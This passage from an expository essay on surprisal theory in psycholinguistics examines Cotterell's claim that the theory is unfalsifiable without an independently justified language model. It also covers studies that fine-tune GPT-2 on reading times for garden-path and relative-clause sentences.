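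Zhou and colleagues suggest that the predicted delays may be too short because reading time rises more than proportionally with the change in belief. The eye-tracking study ruled out that kind of explanation for GPT-2's surprisal by comparing matched words. The same comparison could be made here between filler words and critical words that change beliefs about structure by the same amount. If the critical words still caused far more rereading, the size of the change in belief wouldn't be enough to explain the difference, and the case for a separate repair process would be much stronger.

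## Whether surprisal theory can be refuted

The garden-path results count against surprisal theory only if a language model's probabilities are close to a reader's, so a defender can keep the theory and reject the language model. In July 2026, Ryan Cotterell argued in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that this defence is always available, because some language model's surprisals will match any pattern of reading difficulty. He concludes that surprisal theory is true by construction, and so predicts nothing, until its supporters specify a language model and justify that choice without relying on reading times.

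### A language model for any pattern of difficulty

The proof starts with the difficulties and derives the probabilities from them. Suppose only three words can follow a particular sentence opening, and their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3 in some arbitrary unit. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of minus each difficulty, then dividing each result by their total, 0.553, gives three probabilities that add up to 1.

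| Difficulty | *e* to the power of minus the difficulty | Probability | Surprisal in natural-log units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.592, which is the negative natural logarithm of 0.553. Difficulty therefore rises in a straight line with surprisal, as the theory predicts. The same steps work for any other three numbers, and for a vocabulary of any size:

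q(word | context) = e^(−difficulty of the word) / Σ e^(−difficulty of each possible next word)

Doing this for every context produces a complete language model, regardless of how people read. If readers slowed down at every word containing the letter *k*, some language model would assign those words low probabilities.

The proof requires a language model's probabilities for all finite sentences to add up to 1. They won't if the chance of stopping shrinks too quickly as a sentence gets longer, because some of the probability then goes to sentences that never end. Cotterell shows that this can't happen if the difficulty of ending a sentence stays below a fixed limit, however long the sentence is. People slow down at the ends of sentences, but the delay doesn't seem to grow with sentence length, so the condition is easy to meet.

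Nobody could use such a model to predict reading times, because they would need to know all the difficulties before building it. Its existence shows only that the statement "difficulty is linear in surprisal under some language model" is compatible with any pattern of difficulty.

### A baseline that moves with the context

The proof relies on a baseline that can change from one context to the next. Suppose that after a different beginning, the same three words have difficulties of 4, 5 and 6. The procedure gives them the same probabilities as before, but the constant that separates difficulty from surprisal rises from 0.592 to 3.592. Cotterell includes such a baseline in his statement of surprisal theory, arguing that researchers' control variables absorb it.

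They absorb only some of it. Oh and Schuler's regressions allow a separate baseline for each reader, each word, and either each sentence or each reader's encounter with a sentence. Those in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) allow one for each reader and one for each sentence. Neither study allows one for each context. Controls such as a word's position vary within a sentence, but each has an average weight that applies to the whole dataset. The same is true of entropy, which *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) found to predict reading times beyond surprisal. Most contexts in ordinary text occur only once, so a completely free baseline could match the single reading time in each and would make surprisal pointless there.

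If the baseline is the same for all contexts, the theory does rule out a context that makes every possible word harder than it is in another context, because probability that some words lose must go to others. For example, if the three words are the only possible ones, no language model can match difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 in one context and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. All three words would have to be less probable in the second context, so their probabilities could not add up to 1 in both.

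This is a real prediction, but researchers can rarely test it, because they don't measure every word that could have come next. If the baseline stays at 0.592 in the second context, difficulties of 4, 5 and 6 require probabilities of 0.033, 0.012 and 0.004, which add up to about 0.05. If the vocabulary contains other words, the remaining 0.95 can belong to words that nobody tested.

A novel or a newspaper gives even more freedom in choosing the probabilities, since it shows only one continuation of each context. Suppose the baseline is 280 milliseconds and each bit adds 10. A word that took 340 milliseconds needs 6 bits, or a probability of 1/64, and the other 63/64 can go to words the author didn't write. Probabilities chosen this way can match any series of reading times, provided the baseline is no higher than the shortest time. Cotterell's complaint about testing the theory on ordinary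 texts therefore doesn't depend on the moving baseline, although his theorem does.

### The text as the standard

Cotterell accepts that no defender of surprisal theory thinks just any language model will do. Hale limited the choice to grammars whose rules readers were assumed to use. In Cotterell's account, researchers who adopted neural networks replaced that limit with a mostly unstated idea, which he calls the corpus assumption. This is the idea that the right language model is the one that generated the text, meaning the true probabilities with which writers produce their words.

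Cotterell explains why this mattered by comparing surprisal theory to natural selection. Critics of Darwin complained that "survival of the fittest" is empty if the fittest are those that leave the most offspring, and Karl Popper once called natural selection a "metaphysical research programme". In 1979, Mills and Beatty answered by defining fitness as an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce, which depends on its body, its behaviour and its environment. A biologist can study those before counting offspring, so the prediction that fitter organisms will leave more offspring can turn out to be wrong.

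The corpus assumption, that the probabilities relevant to reading are the true probabilities of the text, made surprisal theory testable. Researchers can estimate these probabilities without measuring reading times. If the assumption is correct, no other probabilities should predict reading times better, so a language model should fit reading times best when it comes closest to the text's true probabilities. Larger models have come to predict text better but reading times worse, so Cotterell considers the corpus assumption refuted.

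Cotterell adds a caveat about misspecified models, which can't reproduce the true probabilities whatever values their weights take. Training moves such a model towards its closest possible approximation, and its fit to reading times could rise and then fall during training even if the true probabilities would fit best. He thinks modern networks are flexible enough to come close to the true probabilities, but says this is an assumption. He also leaves open whether the trend would reverse for models of conversation rather than web text.

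Even without this trend, there is reason to doubt the corpus assumption. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, point out that millions of people wrote the text in a typical training corpus, often revising it over long periods. The true probabilities of such a text reflect its writers' combined knowledge, including facts that many readers don't know, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace.

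Hopton and colleagues therefore distinguish the probabilities behind the text from those in a reader's head, and recommend that estimates of word frequency approximate both. The two aims can conflict. Researchers have long judged frequency counts by how well they predict the time people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. A collection of text chosen because its counts predict these times well, such as film subtitles, needn't be the largest or most representative.

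### Training a model on the readers

If a model trained on text doesn't give the right probabilities, one can try to estimate them from reading data. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on eye-tracking data to reduce the error in predicted reading times. The researchers trained each model on one of three English datasets and tested it on held-out data from the same dataset or on another dataset. Fine-tuning increased the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal by 2% to 81%, but these figures come from the best point in each training run, chosen using the test data. The models also became worse at predicting text.

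Cotterell's argument shows that a language model can predict reading times more accurately without being closer to the reader's own, contrary to what the researchers reasoned. If part of a delay comes from repairing a misread sentence, training the model on reading times will raise its surprisal to account for the repair time. The model will then fit the delay without resembling anyone's expectations.

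Yoshida and colleagues did the same with garden-path sentences, to find out whether any neural language model could explain the delays in reading them through surprisal. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Huang and colleagues' self-paced reading times and tested it on sentences that shared none of the misleading verbs or critical words with the training sentences. Fine-tuning could have lengthened the predicted delay just by lowering surprisal everywhere else, which would increase the number of milliseconds per bit. To prevent this, the researchers estimated the regression weights from words outside the critical region and penalised changes to them.

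The table gives the share of the human delay that GPT-2 small predicted at the word after the critical one.

| Garden-path sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl *fed* the lamb remained relatively calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl *found* the lamb remained relatively calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl *attacked* the lamb remained relatively calm | 15% | 73% |

Fine-tuning also put the three types in the right order of difficulty. A model trained only on the *fed* type predicted a delay of 51.5 milliseconds for the *found* type, up from 9.6, and 48.9 for the *attacked* type, up from 18.1. The models' fit to three collections of ordinary self-paced reading data also improved. However, the models became worse at predicting text (the perplexity of GPT-2 small on the Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80) and scored slightly lower on a test of grammar.

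So the failure of existing language models on garden-path sentences doesn't prove that surprisal can't explain how people process them. Yoshida and colleagues are more worried by how well their method worked. They warn that surprisal theory could become "unfalsifiable in practice" if researchers may train a model in any way they like.

They therefore tried the method on a delay that most psycholinguists attribute to memory. People read *attacked* more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and the usual explanation is that they have to retrieve *the reporter* from further back. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted slower reading at the verb in the second sentence instead. Afterwards, even the best of them predicted only 22% of the human difference at the verb, and in most cases the models fit ordinary reading less well than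 before.

This is some reassurance that fine-tuning can't reproduce just any result. But it was one attempt with 24 pairs of sentences, and Yoshida and colleagues say more varied data might overcome the limit. Cotterell's theorem implies that a language model matching the relative-clause results exists, whether or not anyone can train GPT-2 to match them.

A better check on a fine-tuned model is to test it on a different measurement. Surprisal theory assumes that one set of probabilities underlies all of a reader's behaviour, so surprisals that fit self-paced reading should also fit eye movements, though the number of milliseconds per bit may differ. The eye-tracking study of garden-path sentences found that ordinary GPT-2 predicts about the right delay when people read on without looking back (12 milliseconds predicted, 17 observed). Fine-tuning made the predicted self-paced delays four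 to ten times as long. If the forward delays grew in proportion, the model would predict about 50 milliseconds or more, well above the observed 17. Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading times, so this remains to be tested, and the fine-tuned model could fail.

### Two replies

A defender of surprisal theory could say that the corpus assumption was always justified by what the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis, in which people's expectations should match the statistics of their environment because that allows the best predictions. But readers have limited memory and experience, so they will fall short of the best predictions, and a model that predicts text better than they can will fit them worse. On this view, the decline in fit with larger models is evidence of bounded rationality, which means doing as well as one can with limited resources.

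Cotterell welcomes this reply because it bases the choice of language model on something other than reading times. But he wants the limits named in advance. Otherwise, someone could explain away every failed prediction by invoking a new limit, just as they could before by choosing a different language model.

The other reply comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists never test a theory alone. Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration, and no observation could contradict it if "force" meant whatever makes the equation true. Physicists test it together with separate laws for particular forces, such as gravity. Similarly, psycholinguists test surprisal theory together with a language model, so a failed prediction may be due to the language model rather than the theory.

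Lakatos called a theory progressive if its repairs keep predicting new facts, and degenerating if they only accommodate old failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, proposed an unknown planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan, and gives Yoshida and colleagues' fine-tuning as his example.

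That is a little harsh, because their model did predict delays in constructions it hadn't been trained on. But in all three constructions, readers interpret the words up to *the lamb* in a way that leaves no place for the next verb. A model that learned to assign high surprisal to such verbs would do well on all of them. The better fit to ordinary text is also weak support, since *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* got a better fit by training on ordinary reading times. Neptune was convincing because astronomers could look for it with a telescope, without relying on the orbit of Uranus. Psycholinguists would need a similarly independent way to find out what readers expect.

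### What to settle before looking at reading times

Cotterell asks supporters of the theory to justify which family of language models they consider and how they pick one model from it. Neither choice may depend on the reading times they want to explain.

Evidence about memory could help with both. Recall experiments can estimate how quickly people forget words, and that rate can set how much of the context a reader retains in lossy-context surprisal. Cotterell considers the best existing version only partly independent, because it uses a principle to derive what readers remember but still takes the word probabilities from GPT-2.

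He also cites De Varda and Marelli (2024), who gave recent words more weight in GPT-2, as evidence that realistic forgetting improves the fit. But according to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, they chose how much extra weight to give by checking the fit to reading times, which is the circularity Cotterell warns against. The fleeting-memory study is a better example of what he wants. Its researchers took the shape of the forgetting curve from memory research. When the first version learned language poorly, they let the model remember the latest few words perfectly, which improved its learning. They made this change without using reading times, so the model's poorer fit to reading times counts against that account of memory in that kind of network, and shows that an independently chosen constraint can fail.

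Researchers must also settle in advance what experience of language they assume a reader has. Cotterell sees two problems with training models only on as much language as a child encounters. With so little text, a model's predictions depend heavily on its design and training method, which then need their own justification. Researchers would also have to show that adults still read according to the statistics of what they heard as children.

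Yoshida and colleagues suggest a similar restriction on training, which could rule out their own fine-tuned models. They also suggest claiming that readers' brains represent the competing analyses of a sentence, with the probabilities that Hale's and Levy's equations require. Evidence from the brain could then contradict surprisal theory. The theory would also become incompatible with reanalysis, since readers wouldn't need to build an analysis they already had. At present both can be true, because a purely computational-level theory can assign a probability to an analysis that no reader has in mind. Supporters who made this claim about the brain would have to defend the theory at Marr's lower levels too.

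For garden-path sentences, some of the evidence could come from asking people to complete the sentence. Cloze tasks measure rare words poorly, but the extra surprisal of *was* in "The hiker found the dog was" comes from the improbability of a new clause, and many different words can continue the sentence that way. If 5 out of 100 people continue "The hiker found the dog" in a way that makes *the dog* the subject of a new clause, the change of structure adds about 4.3 bits, or roughly 9 milliseconds at the 2 milliseconds per bit found in self-paced reading. The completion task could underestimate readers' surprisal, because people who have time to think may consider continuations that they would miss while reading. Still, anyone who attributes a much longer delay to surprisal would have to explain why readers expect a new clause so much less than the people who complete the sentence.
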